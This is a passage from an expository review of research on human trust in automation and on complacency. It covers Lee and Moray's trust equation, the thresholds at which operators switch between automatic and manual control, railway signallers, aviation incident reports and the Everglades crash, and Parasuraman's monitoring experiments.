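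T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.740(0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.062(0.210) P(t−1).

T is trust on the 1 to 10 scale, t is the current trial, and t−1 is the previous trial. F is the size of the fault, coded as 1 for 15 per cent, 2 for 20 per cent, 3 for 30 per cent and 4 for 35 per cent. P is the combined performance of the operator and the automation, as a percentage of the best possible.

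The first term carries 57 per cent of the previous trial's trust into the present one. The next subtracts 0.74 points for each step in the fault code, so a 35 per cent fault immediately lowers trust by 2.96 points. Each percentage point of performance adds 0.062 points.

The remaining two terms correct for the previous trial's fault and performance, which that trial's trust already reflects. Without them, 57 per cent of each effect would carry over into the current trial. The fault correction subtracts 40 percentage points, leaving 17, and the performance correction subtracts 21, leaving 36.

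Because the equation has a separate fault term, trust can fall even when the operator keeps production up. This agrees with Muir and Moray's finding that a harmless sign of incompetence reduced trust. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) gives a shorter version of the equation that includes only trust and performance. That version cannot represent an operator who gets a good result from a pump she has stopped trusting.

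Lee and Moray's equation looks back only one trial because adding the trial before last, and then earlier ones, did not improve the fit to their data. Moray concluded that people in this experiment did not use more than "one back". Earlier trials can still matter in the equation, because trust on the previous trial depends partly on trust on the trial before it.

The equation describes changes in trust better than it describes the level of trust. With no faults and performance steady at 80 per cent, it settles at a reasonable trust value of about 9.1. With perfect performance, it settles at about 11.4, which is above the scale's maximum of 10.

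The fault codes are also unevenly spaced. In the equation, going from a 15 to a 20 per cent fault lowers an operator's trust by 0.74 points, and so does going from 20 to 30, because each is one step. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, note from earlier studies that small errors can greatly reduce trust, while people become less sensitive as errors grow. The equation is a poor test of this pattern because it subtracts the same amount for every step.

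### How long a loss of trust lasts

Inertia makes trust recover gradually after a fault. In a hypothetical example, a fault lowers an operator's trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and 60 per cent of any loss carries over to the next trial. If nothing else goes wrong, 12 points of the loss remain after one trial, 7.2 after two and 4.3 after three.

The published equation gives a different pattern because of its corrections. The table shows the loss of trust, on the 1 to 10 scale, from a 35 per cent fault that lasts for one trial. The calculation uses the published coefficients and an invented drop in performance of 20 percentage points in that trial, after which performance returns to normal.

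| Trial | Loss from the fault itself | Loss from poorer performance | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the fault | 2.96 | 1.24 | 4.20 |
| One trial later | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Two trials later | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Three trials later | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

Operators regain more than three-quarters of the lost trust on the first trial after the fault, and the rest more gradually. Trust will recover more slowly if the plant keeps producing badly for a few trials after the repair, perhaps because the operator is still refilling a vat.

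A continuous fault reduces trust further with each trial. If performance stays the same, a 35 per cent fault lowers trust by 2.96 points on the first trial, and the total loss grows to 3.46 points by the second and 3.75 by the third before levelling off at about 4.1. By the same equation, an operator who learns to work around the fault and brings production back up will regain some trust, even though the pump is still faulty.

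Later experiments suggest that trust falls more easily than it rises. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people looked at a series of pictures and then had to pick out the ones they had seen. On each of 40 trials they chose between two pictures, saw what an automated aid recommended, made a final choice and rated their trust in the aid. The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the trials, depending on the group. Its failures changed people's trust more than its successes did.

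The Lee and Moray equation captures part of this asymmetry because it includes a separate penalty for faults. But it treats equal rises and falls in performance as having equal and opposite effects on trust, and it doesn't account for how well the operator would have done alone. In the picture task, a success by the aid raised trust more when the person's first choice had been wrong. A failure by the aid lowered trust more when the final answer was also wrong, and slightly more when the person's first choice had been right.

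Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed an aid's reliability over 300 trials of a colour-identification task. Trust fell as the aid got worse, but it also fell in a group whose aid improved from 50 to 100 per cent. People who at first expected a good aid would lose trust on finding it right only half the time, and inertia could then delay the recovery. But an equation in which trust follows performance would still predict a rise at some point as the aid kept improving.

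### Trust compared with self-confidence

Trust alone was not enough to predict when operators would take manual control. An operator may have little trust in a heater controller but be even less sure that she can run the heater herself. Operators in Lee's second experiment therefore rated both their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand. Lee and Moray developed this comparison between trust and self-confidence in their 1994 paper.

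The basic rule is that operators tend to use automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and manual control when it does not. Gao and Lee add that in the 1994 model use also depends on how much the operator used automatic control before and on her individual bias towards one mode or the other. In outline,

A(t) = aA(t−1) + b[T(t) − S(t)] + c,

where A is the percentage of time in automatic mode, T is trust and S is self-confidence. The number a sets how far habit carries over, b sets how strongly the operator responds to the difference, and c is her bias.

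Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5 and b is 10, which are not published values. Two operators both trust a controller 2 points more than they trust themselves, but after a lasting fault they both trust it 1 point less than themselves. The first operator has a bias of 30 towards automation. Her use of automatic control falls from 100 per cent to 70, then 55, then about 48, and is heading for 40. The second operator has a bias of only 5, and uses automatic control 50 per cent of the time at first, then 20, then 5, then not at all. A researcher who knew only their trust and self-confidence ratings would have expected both to behave the same way.

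Lee's model of trust, self-confidence and individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in operators' use of the three automatic controllers. The model also described what operators did in his third experiment, which used different faults. Operators' individual biases corresponded to their general attitudes towards automation.

These high percentages do not measure the effect of trust and self-confidence alone. An operator who stays in automatic mode for the whole experiment is easy to predict from her previous trial or her bias, whatever she thinks of the controller. A rule that predicted when operators switched between automatic and manual control would be much better evidence that trust and self-confidence matter.

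Later work generally supports considering trust and self-confidence together. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research in which people could choose whether to have automatic help. Their choice seemed to depend on a combination of trust and self-confidence, but not on the automation's accuracy or the task's difficulty. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction* uses data from 340 people to model trust and self-confidence as linked states, and also finds that decisions to rely on a system depend on both together.

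The two ratings are related, however. In the picture task, people judged the aid partly by comparing its answers with their own. Rittenberg and colleagues found that an aid's reliability influenced trust more when people's self-confidence increased, perhaps because someone who is sure of her own answer can tell when the aid is wrong.

### A threshold for switching

Operators did not always change their use of automation as gradually as the outline equation predicts, such as from 70 to 55 per cent automatic. Gao and Lee analysed an experiment in which 24 people ran a later version of the pasteurizer in four-minute trials. They found that people typically spent either all or none of a trial in automatic mode. An average of 60 per cent could therefore mean that six operators in ten had left the automation on throughout.

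Gao and Lee explained this with a threshold. In their model, an operator's preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence, but she switches modes only when this difference passes the threshold in either direction. Suppose the threshold is 1 point on a 10-point scale and her self-confidence stays at 6. She starts in automatic mode with a trust of 8. A fault lowers her trust to 5.5, which is below her self-confidence, but she leaves the automation on. If her trust drops to 4.5, she switches to manual control. After the repair, she does not switch back until her trust is above 7.

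At a trust of 6.5, then, she may be in either mode, depending on which one she started in. If she had never taken over, she would still be in automatic. So the rule that operators use automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence is only roughly true, even for someone whose ratings are perfectly accurate.

The experiment was well suited to separating trust from self-confidence because some faults affected the automatic control and others affected only the manual control. A fault in manual control gives operators reason to doubt their own performance but not the automation. Half of the participants also heard sounds that indicated the plant's state, while the others heard meaningless noise. The informative sounds reduced the inertia of trust, so people who heard them lost and regained trust more quickly.

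Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators in each of the four conditions, and the model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how people divided their time. They chose the model's settings partly to fit the same data, so this does not show how well it would predict a new group. The threshold was essential to the fit. In the condition where the model accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, removing the threshold reduced this to 6 per cent, and setting it much too high reduced it to 4 per cent.

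Inertia in trust added surprisingly little to the model's fit. When Gao and Lee let trust and self-confidence follow the operator's latest beliefs immediately, the fit in that condition fell only from 79 to 77 per cent, partly because beliefs in the model already lag behind events. The small drop also means it is hard to tell from a record of who switched and when whether trust recovers slowly or operators are just reluctant to change modes.

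The model also accounts for what operators can observe. Air traffic controllers can see how well a radar is working even when they don't use its information, but someone can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In the orange juice plant, every trial began in automatic mode, so operators regularly saw how the automation was doing. They could find out how good they were at manual control only by trying it, so an operator who wrongly thought she was bad at it might never learn otherwise.

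### Watching the controllers

In a fourth experiment, Lee studied the information operators used while they ran the plant. Operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray had found the same relationship, with operators checking less as their trust rose.

Lee also calculated how likely an operator was to look at each piece of information immediately after another. Two operators could check a pump equally often but learn different things about it. One might usually look from the pump's flow to the level in the vat, which would reveal whether the pump was delivering what its display showed, while the other might keep returning to the flow. Certain patterns were associated with poor performance.

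A record of when operators used automatic or manual control would not show how closely they monitored the system. An operator who checks a possibly faulty pump every few seconds and one who never looks at it could both spend the whole trial in automatic mode.

### Workload and risk

Riley, the psychologist who later wrote the 1997 review with Parasuraman, was developing a broader account of reliance at about the same time. He treated trust as only one influence on what operators do, and not necessarily the deciding one. Lee and See cite his 1994 work when they separate trust from reliance.

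A heavy workload can keep an operator in automatic mode regardless of how much she trusts the automation, as happened with the boiler operator who had alarms to deal with elsewhere. Fatigue could have the same effect towards the end of a night shift.

Riley proposed in 1989 that danger affects how much people rely on automation, and Raeth and Reising report that his 1994 experiments confirmed this. People relied on automation less when an error could have more serious consequences and the automation had already proved unreliable. In one experiment, danger had no effect on trust until the automation had failed a second time.

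His results also suggest that people switch automation off faster than they switch it back on. Riley gave Raeth and Reising a reason for this. If a pilot can do an automated task by hand, and the automation mainly saves effort, missing a failure is worse than missing a recovery, because staying with a faulty autopilot may do far more harm than flying manually for a few extra minutes.

Raeth and Reising tried to combine these findings with the 1992 equation to predict how much work a fighter pilot would hand over to a computer. They added danger and a longer memory, and gave experienced pilots a more balanced view of past events. In a simulated three-hour mission with two failures, the experienced pilot's trust fell to 46 and then 45 per cent of its maximum, and the inexperienced pilot's to 45 and then 42.

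No pilots took part in this simulation, and the small difference between the two comes from the researchers' assumptions. They also had to extend the fault scale to cover a total failure, which Lee and Moray had never tested. They coded it as 5, just one step above a 35 per cent fault, but Lee recommended that 5 stand for a fault of about 45 per cent. Riley pointed out that his own task and the pasteurizer both ran much more slowly than events in a military aircraft.

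### Signallers and automatic route setting

Balfe and colleagues studied railway signallers who used automation in their daily work. Automatic Route Setting had been running on parts of the British railway for several decades. It sets train routes according to the timetable and determines which trains should go first when some are late. Signallers supervise it and try to minimise delays. The system does not show which route it will set next, so they have to judge from experience when to step in.

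The researchers observed experienced signallers in four signalling centres for 90 minutes at a time. They recorded whether each was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling, which they called "quiet time". The signallers also gave their opinions on nine aspects of the system in a questionnaire, including its reliability, competence and predictability, and how well they understood it. The researchers expected signallers who trusted the system less to monitor and intervene more and to have less quiet time.

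Signallers behaved quite differently from one another even when their workstation conditions were very similar. Groups that differed in how much they intervened, or in their quiet time, also differed significantly on some aspects of trust. Understanding of the automation was the strongest of these aspects, whereas laboratory studies had consistently pointed to reliability and competence.

A signaller who understands the system can anticipate what it will do with a late train and has less need to step in as a precaution. But stepping in less could also improve understanding, since a signaller who regularly lets the system work and watches the result has more chance to learn how it behaves. An observational study like this cannot distinguish between these explanations.

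Interventions are also an imperfect sign of distrust. Balfe and colleagues class them as disuse, but they mention that signallers have some tasks the system cannot do. A signaller may also know something about a particular train that is not in the timetable. Overriding the system for that reason would be part of supervising it well, and would reveal little about her general opinion of it.

In a pilot study, signallers sometimes sat up and watched the screen with a hand on the trackerball, waiting for the right moment to intervene. At other times they sat back and watched. The researchers therefore recorded active and passive monitoring separately, a distinction that a simple count of how often someone checked would not show.

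### Real and apparent conflicts

The laboratory findings about competence are probably compatible with the railway findings about understanding. Muir, Lee and Moray deliberately made some controllers less competent than others, which gave operators large differences to react to. Railways only use signalling systems that are highly reliable. If every signaller thinks the system is competent, competence cannot explain why some intervene more than others, although all of them would presumably stop trusting it if it began to fail.

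The studies also measured different kinds of use. Lee and Moray's operators chose between automatic and manual control, but signallers rarely turn off Automatic Route Setting completely except during extreme disruption. More often, they disable it for one section of track or set a route before it can. Nearly all of them would have appeared to rely on automation nearly all the time under the pasteurizer study's measure, which would have missed the differences that Balfe and colleagues found.

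Riley's findings on risk are also consistent with Lee's results. In Lee's experiments, a spoiled batch of simulated juice harmed nobody, and the stakes were much the same on every trial. Because risk hardly varied, it could not account for much of the variation in use, so trust and self-confidence could explain most of that variation even if risk has a large effect elsewhere.

A more serious disagreement is about how risk affects the use of automation. Gao and Lee suggest that when a decision is important or risky, people need a larger difference between trust and self-confidence before they switch modes. An operator already in automatic mode would then stay in it longer after a fault if the stakes were high. Riley, however, found that people relied less on unreliable automation when the possible consequences were worse. Both could be true if risk makes people more cautious about switching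 and also less willing to use a faulty machine, but a model would then need to include two separate effects of risk.

The slow return to automation that Riley found also seems to conflict with the 1992 equation, in which most of the lost trust returns within a trial of a brief fault. The two would be compatible if operators switched back only when their trust reached a certain threshold, since trust could recover quickly and still remain below that threshold for some time. To test this, researchers would need to ask people who had switched to manual control to rate their trust after the repair, then compare when their trust recovered with when they turned the automation back on.

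The evidence on general attitudes is harder to reconcile. Lee found that his operators' biases matched their attitudes to automation, while two studies in Parasuraman and Riley's review found no relationship between attitudes and reliance. Lee's comparison may be more sensitive, because he first accounted for trust, self-confidence and previous use, and then compared attitudes with the preference that remained. But his result could also be specific to the juice plant, where operators had few other reasons to prefer one mode and could follow their tastes with little consequence.

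## How complacency became a question about monitoring

Operators in both Muir's and Lee's experiments checked a machine less when they trusted it more. People in aviation already called crews complacent when they checked too little. A paper by John McDonald and William Barnhart in the International Society of Air Safety Investigators' *Proceedings 1977* (1977) has a title that begins "Complacency – It Kills". Using the word this way names a cause of accidents and also puts blame on the people who had them. Over the next decade or so, psychologists began to ask instead how well anybody can monitor a system that rarely fails.

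### A code for incident reports

In April 1976 NASA began collecting reports of hazardous occurrences from pilots, air traffic controllers and anyone else involved in aviation. It ran this Aviation Safety Reporting System under an agreement with the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, which offered people who reported a limited waiver of disciplinary action. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes the first three months, when 1,464 reports arrived. In a sample of these, 62 per cent came from aircrew and 34 per cent from controllers. Staff removed anything that identified the reporter, then summarised and classified the reports for a computer file.

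Complacency was one of several codes for behaviour. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the coding manual, which defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may make someone less vigilant and that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition combines a feeling, a belief about the system and a possible lapse of attention. An analyst can check the belief against whether the system was working, but it is much harder to tell from a written summary whether a pilot felt self-satisfied. Because reduced vigilance is only a possible result, a pilot could also be complacent and miss nothing.

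The least clear word in the manual's definition is "unjustified", which could describe any false assumption or only one that the person had some reason to suspect. In May 1976 the radar data processing at Miami's air traffic control centre failed for five minutes. The indication that should have warned controllers that their display was frozen also failed, so they saw an apparently normal picture. A controller who kept trusting the display would have been wrong, but nothing on it gave any reason for doubt. The aviation authorities treated this as an equipment problem and were already installing a program with better fault messages.

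Incident reports were also a poor measure of how dangerous complacency is. Billings and colleagues valued many reporters' careful explanations of their own mistakes, but the reporters wrote them after learning that something had gone wrong. A crew that checked its instruments just as seldom on an uneventful flight had nothing to report. Even if every report with the code was accurate, nobody could calculate the risk without knowing how many other crews had behaved the same way and landed safely.

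### The Everglades crash

On 29 December 1972 an Eastern Airlines L-1011, a wide-bodied jet with sophisticated automatic systems, was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. Air traffic control sent the aircraft west at 2,000 feet, and the autopilot flew it while the crew investigated. The captain and first officer removed the light fitting to check the bulb, then struggled to reassemble it.

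Meanwhile the autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow downward spiral. A chime sounded to warn the crew that they had left their altitude. A radar operator in Miami saw the descent on his screen and asked them an ambiguous question. They flew into the ground without realising that they were descending.

An analyst could reasonably apply NASA's later definition of complacency to this crew, who behaved as if the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet when it was not. Complacency would explain why capable pilots did not read their altimeters, but not why they crashed on this flight, since crews relied on autopilots every night and nearly all of them arrived safely.

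Several other things contributed that night. The bulb occupied both pilots at once, and each may have assumed that someone else was watching the altitude. It was not obvious that the autopilot had disengaged. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, remark that autopilots have a disconcerting way of failing "gracefully", and mention a Boeing 707 over the Atlantic that lost 30,000 feet after a similar disengagement before its crew recovered. The radar operator's question might have saved the aircraft if it had been about altitude.

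The explanation affects the remedy. An airline that blames complacency will probably tell its pilots to be more careful. One that considers the other circumstances might require one pilot to fly while the other deals with a fault, or ask the manufacturer for a more noticeable disengagement warning. Wiener and Curry classify the accident as a "failure to monitor", which at least describes what the crew did not do and leaves the reason open.

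### Wiener's doubts about the word

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry, of NASA, still used the term in places. A diagram in their paper lists complacency, boredom and the erosion of competence as risks of automation, and contrasts them with the fatigue and high workload of manual flying. They also quote a letter from a flight training manager who had noticed that automation tended "to breed inactivity or complacency". He was describing first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the L-1011 and then returned to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains.

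The manager blamed the aircraft these first officers had been flying. He called the officers conscientious and above average, so he evidently did not think their character was weak. But his letter is only one person's impression, and loss of practice could explain much of what he saw. The company responded by doubling the time these officers spent training on actual routes, which would help a pilot whose skills had faded whether or not his attitude had changed.

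In 1981 Wiener gave a paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. Singh, Singh and colleagues, in *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, quote his definition of complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". "Index of suspicion" comes from medicine, where it means how readily a doctor considers a particular disease. Wiener's definition leaves out the self-satisfaction that "complacency" usually implies and describes only how little a person expects a problem. A low index of suspicion is not necessarily a mistake, because a pilot ought to be less suspicious of an instrument that has failed once in ten years than of one that fails every week.

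*Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, credits the 1981 paper with a passage saying that experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency, although they should prevent accidents. The passage lists the results, which include rushed checklists, poor monitoring of instruments, shortcuts and bad judgement. If complacency can come from good training and lead to almost any kind of error, an investigator can find it in nearly every accident, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would disprove the finding.

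Later critics made this point more generally. According to SKYbrary's aviation safety entry *Complacency*, they argued that such terms replace one broad term with another when they should break it down into smaller parts. An investigator learns little more from "the crew were complacent" than from "the crew did not check". It would be more useful to know what the crew last looked at, when they looked, and what they expected to happen next.

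### Reliability as part of the problem

Wiener and Curry also suggested that the equipment's reliability could affect whether people notice its failures. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect malfunctions and become good at handling them, while operators of very reliable equipment rarely have any to detect. Wiener and Curry thought an intermediate level could be "quite insidious", because the operator would get an impression of high reliability and might then be unable to handle a failure.

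They offered this only as a plausible idea, and it combines two measures, the chance that a crew misses a failure when it happens and the total number of failures crews miss. The invented figures below show how the two can diverge.

| Failures per 1,000 flights | Share of failures that crews miss | Missed failures per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 per cent | 1 |
| 10 | 50 per cent | 5 |
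| 0.1 | 80 per cent | 0.08 |

Crews with the most reliable equipment are the least likely to notice a failure when one occurs, but they miss the fewest failures overall because their equipment so rarely fails. The equipment in the middle row is the most dangerous. An airline that replaced it with the most reliable kind would be much safer, even though its crews would notice a smaller share of failures.

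A few years later, Wiener wrote in *Cockpit Automation* that reliability might itself be part of the problem, because the equipment had become so dependable that it was questionable whether pilots could monitor it effectively. His claim was about pilots in general. If almost anyone would gradually stop noticing the state of a machine that always works, choosing more conscientious pilots will not help much, and researchers have to study the task of monitoring itself.

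### Monitoring as sampling

Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, describes normal supervisory control as essentially a search. The operator knows what value each variable should have and how far it may stray, and scans the displays to check that everything is within limits. A conventional plant requires very little other action until something goes wrong. Moray thought that detecting failures was perhaps the central task of supervisory control.

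An operator can read only a small part of the control room accurately at any moment, because human vision is highly directional and the displays may be spread over a large area. Suppose she has 20 displays and spends three seconds on each, so that a full round takes a minute. If a fault appears on a display just after she has looked at it, she will not see the fault for nearly a minute, and the average delay will be about half a minute. These delays occur even though she works continuously and ignores no display, because she can watch only one of the 20 at a time.

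Operators therefore take samples, and have to decide what to look at and how often. Moray lists several properties of real working environments that can help them. Most supervised processes change slowly, and operators can usually make a reasonable guess about a system's immediate future from its present state. If a tank was half full a minute ago, it is probably about half full now. The parts of a plant also affect one another, so an operator who sees a normal flow out of a pump can infer something about the pressure going in. Finally, some events matter more than others, even if they are equally likely.

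A sensible operator will therefore look more often at a variable that changes quickly, is close to its limit, would have serious consequences if misjudged or cannot be inferred from other readings. For the same reasons, she will look less often at a controller that has never failed. Calling this behaviour complacent requires saying how often she should have looked, given everything else she had to watch. Neither NASA's definition nor Wiener's provides a way to do this.

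Looking also takes effort, and designers can increase or reduce it. In 1980 engineers were beginning to replace walls of instruments with computer screens on which the operator could call up any set of variables. Operators no longer had to walk around the room, but Moray pointed out that they now had to do something every time they wanted to check a reading. He mentions a widely used keyboard with a "no scroll" key where an operator resting her wrists on the table could easily press it. The screen would then stop working without any sign that it had, so she could look at it every few seconds and learn nothing.

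An operator may also look at the right display and still miss the problem. Wiener and Curry give the example of a pilot who is 100 miles from his destination, flying at 200 miles an hour and burning 100 gallons of fuel an hour. He needs 50 gallons for the remaining half hour, but he has 40. Every instrument may be working properly and showing an unremarkable value, so he has to combine the readings to discover the shortage.

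Most research on vigilance had used much simpler signals, such as a light participants had to detect. Wiener and Curry asked whether performance in complex monitoring also declines with time on watch and, if so, whether the decline is perceptual, cognitive or "criterial". In the fuel example, a tired pilot might fail to see the gauge, read it but not do the calculation, or do the calculation but want more evidence before acting. Only the last involves a change in how suspicious he is.

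Moray found very little direct research on supervisory control and had to extrapolate mainly from conventional laboratory studies. He quotes Jens Rasmussen's warning that participants in such studies have little training, specific instructions and not much to gain or lose, whereas industrial operators usually have extensive training and choose their own strategies. Treating monitoring as sampling gave researchers something to measure, but they still did not know whether operators of reliable machines look too seldom.

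### Controlling by hand or watching

The first question on Wiener and Curry's list was whether a person detects failures better as a monitor or as an active controller. If active controllers detect them better, automation makes failures harder to notice even for a crew with an ideal attitude.

In an experiment published in 1982, Kessel and Wickens had some participants do a tracking task by hand while others watched an autopilot do it. From time to time the system began to respond differently to its controls, and the participants had to detect the change. Those who controlled the system by hand did better.

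The participants who controlled the system by hand had information that the monitors lacked. Someone who moves a control stick knows what input she gave and can compare it with the system's response. If the response changes, she may notice that her usual movement is no longer enough. A person watching an autopilot sees only the result, and the autopilot may partly compensate for the change, much as Bainbridge's controller hid a leak by adding water. The monitors in this experiment could therefore have done worse even if they had watched the screen constantly and been suspicious of the autopilot.

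Kessel and Wickens found that people who first controlled the system by hand were better at monitoring it afterwards than people who had only ever monitored. Some of the benefit of manual control therefore came from earlier practice rather than from controlling the system at the time. Practice seems to have taught people how the system normally responds, which gave them something to compare the autopilot's behaviour with.

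Ephrath and Young had already found in 1981 that, in a demanding cockpit simulator task, people who monitored could detect faults better than people who flew by hand. Flying by hand leaves a pilot less attention for detecting faults. The two results are consistent if manual control gives a person better information but also more work. The better information may outweigh the extra work in a simple tracking task, but the reverse may be true during a difficult landing.

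Both comparisons tested which role made failures easier to detect. The researchers had asked both sets of participants to look for failures, so neither comparison really tested complacency. A complacent operator, in the sense that worried the accident investigators, could have detected the failure but did not look because she assumed all was well.

Thackray and Touchstone came closer to this in 1989. Their participants monitored a simulated air traffic display for conflicts between aircraft, with or without an automated aid that warned of them. The aid failed twice during a two-hour session, once early and once late. If people had become complacent, those with the aid should have been worse at finding the conflicts it missed.

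The evidence for this was weak. People who had the aid responded somewhat more slowly to its first failure, but not to its second. The first failure may have taught them to be more careful, and two failures are very few for measuring how people monitor in general. The participants also had only the traffic display to attend to. Someone with nothing else to do can easily watch an aid and check its work, whereas the crew in the Everglades crash had a light to repair.

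### Four explanations for a missed failure

In an experiment on the benefits and costs of temporary automation, Parasuraman and colleagues gave 24 young adults three tasks to do at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching four meters for abnormal readings, and pumping fuel between tanks. For three groups of six, a computer took over one of these tasks for ten minutes and then gave it back, and the cycle repeated four times. The fourth group never had the automation.

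Automation had some clear benefits, such as more accurate tracking when the computer handled the meters or the fuel. People also did a task about as well after taking it back as they had before handing it over. Wiener and Curry had asked whether there would be a "warmup" delay when a passive monitor became an active controller, and ten minutes of automation caused no lasting loss of performance. The effect could be different for a pilot who has relied on automation for months.

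The researchers had the computer make occasional small errors, which the participants were supposed to note and report later. They reported 50 per cent of the errors in tracking, 40 per cent of those in watching the meters and 25 per cent of those in managing the fuel. Complacency is only one possible explanation for the unreported errors. The researchers did not ask for a report after every block, because they did not want people to search actively for errors, and some participants may have seen an error and forgotten it. Fuel management was also the most complicated task to follow, which may explain why it had the lowest rate.

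A low detection score has several possible causes, and each calls for different evidence.

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | The operator seldom looks because she assumes the machine is working | She looks less often as her trust rises, and misses failures that she detects when doing the same task without automation |
| Poor vigilance | She becomes less able to notice signals during a long watch | Her detection also declines over time when there is no automation to trust |
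| Lack of practice | She looks at the display but does not recognise what is wrong | Her detection improves after she has controlled the system by hand |
| High workload | She knows she should look but has no time | Her detection improves when somebody takes away her other tasks |

These explanations can overlap. A busy operator will save time by looking less at whatever she trusts most, so workload may bring out complacency that would never appear when she had little to do. Wiener and Curry raised a similar possibility when they asked whether automation makes operators less alert or just easier to distract. The Everglades crew were concentrating on a light bulb, so a test of sleepiness would have found nothing unusual.

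These early experiments still lacked the comparison that would best isolate complacency. Kessel and Wickens changed both whether a person or a machine was in control and what people could learn from the controls. Ephrath and Young's result depended on how much other work people had. Thackray and Touchstone compared the same monitoring task with and without an aid, but gave people no competing task. A stronger test would keep the displays, the faults and the other work the same, and change only whether a machine was supposed to catch the faults first. Parasuraman and colleagues came much nearer to this in an experiment published in 1993. Even such a test would show only that people detected fewer faults with automation. A researcher would also have to record where people looked, and decide how often they should look, before concluding that they had checked too little.

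## Experiments on complacency and the dispute over how to define it

Raja Parasuraman's laboratory in Washington made the comparison that earlier studies lacked. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) report two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. An automatic routine monitored the engine for faults, and the participants had to catch any that it missed. They also did two other tasks by hand in the first experiment, but had only the engine to watch in the second.

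The researchers took their hypothesis from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She used the term "premature cognitive commitment" for a fixed opinion that someone forms on first encountering a device and that grows stronger each time the device behaves the same way. Langer thought that routine, repetition and very high or very low workload encouraged such opinions, and pilots of automated aircraft experience all of these conditions. The researchers therefore predicted that people would become complacent with an automatic monitor whose reliability was constant, even if it was far from perfect, and would be more open-minded with one whose reliability kept changing.

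### Constant and variable reliability

In a US Navy report written a year earlier, Parasuraman and colleagues described the procedure of what is evidently the first experiment. Twenty-four adults aged 19 to 43 manually performed the tracking and fuel tasks from the laboratory's experiment on temporary automation, and supervised a computer that monitored the four meters. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one meter's pointer began to fluctuate around the wrong position.

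When the automation detected such a fault, it turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. If she pressed it in time, the pointer jumped back to the centre; otherwise, the fault corrected itself.

| Condition | Faults the automation caught in each ten minutes | Faults left to the participant |
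|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Variable reliability | 14 and 9 in alternate periods | 2 and 7 in alternate periods |

Participants first practised all three tasks by hand, with instructions to give each equal attention. The researchers then told them that the meters would be automated and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks. The researchers also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants must respond to anything it missed. The experiment lasted two hours, split into four sessions. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes to simulate a total failure.

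In the first ten minutes the two groups did not differ significantly, but in every later period the group with variable-reliability automation caught more of the failures. After 40 minutes it was catching over 80 per cent. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of conference papers from this and other laboratories, includes one that gives an average detection rate of only about 32 per cent under constant-reliability automation. The same people had caught more than 75 per cent of the faults when they monitored the meters manually. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

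People with variable automation did better, but not simply because they had more failures to practise on. In the 100 minutes before the automation was switched off, each of them had 45 failures to find, compared with 70 for people with constant low reliability and 20 for those with constant high reliability. Neither constant-reliability subgroup did well, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. The variable and constant groups had also been equally good at finding faults by hand, and they responded at similar speeds.

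Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no difference between high and low constant reliability, and this is their weakest finding. If the subgroups were equal in size, six people used the highly reliable automation, and together they had 12 failures to detect in any ten minutes. One missed failure would have changed the group's score by 8 percentage points. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later tested 120 people who were not pilots, using low, moderate and high reliability and either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automation. They found that high constant reliability did increase complacency.

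In the second experiment of 1993, people who had only the meters to watch detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was, so the failures were easy enough to see. The extra work alone cannot explain the poor results of the first experiment either, because people who did all three tasks by hand still found most of the faults. People missed most of the faults only when they had other work and a machine was supposed to detect the faults. The researchers described this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

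Pilots also monitored less well once the task was automated, but the effect was weaker, so flying experience evidently helped. Morrison includes a comparison of 8 pilots with 12 other people, in which the pilots found about 70 per cent of faults by hand and about 55 per cent of those the automation missed.

### What the missed failures cost

A detection rate of 32 per cent is less bad than it sounds because it applies only to the faults that the automation had already missed. For a rough calculation, suppose that people catch 75 per cent of all faults by hand and 32 per cent of those the automation misses.

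| Arrangement | Caught by the automation | Caught by the person | Total out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything by hand | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Constant, high reliability | 14 | 0.6 | 14.6 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 | 2.2 | 11.2 |

The highly reliable automation still does better than a person working by hand, even when its supervisor is inattentive. With the less reliable automation, complacency makes performance slightly worse than it would be with no automation, much as Wiener and Curry had suspected of equipment of intermediate reliability.

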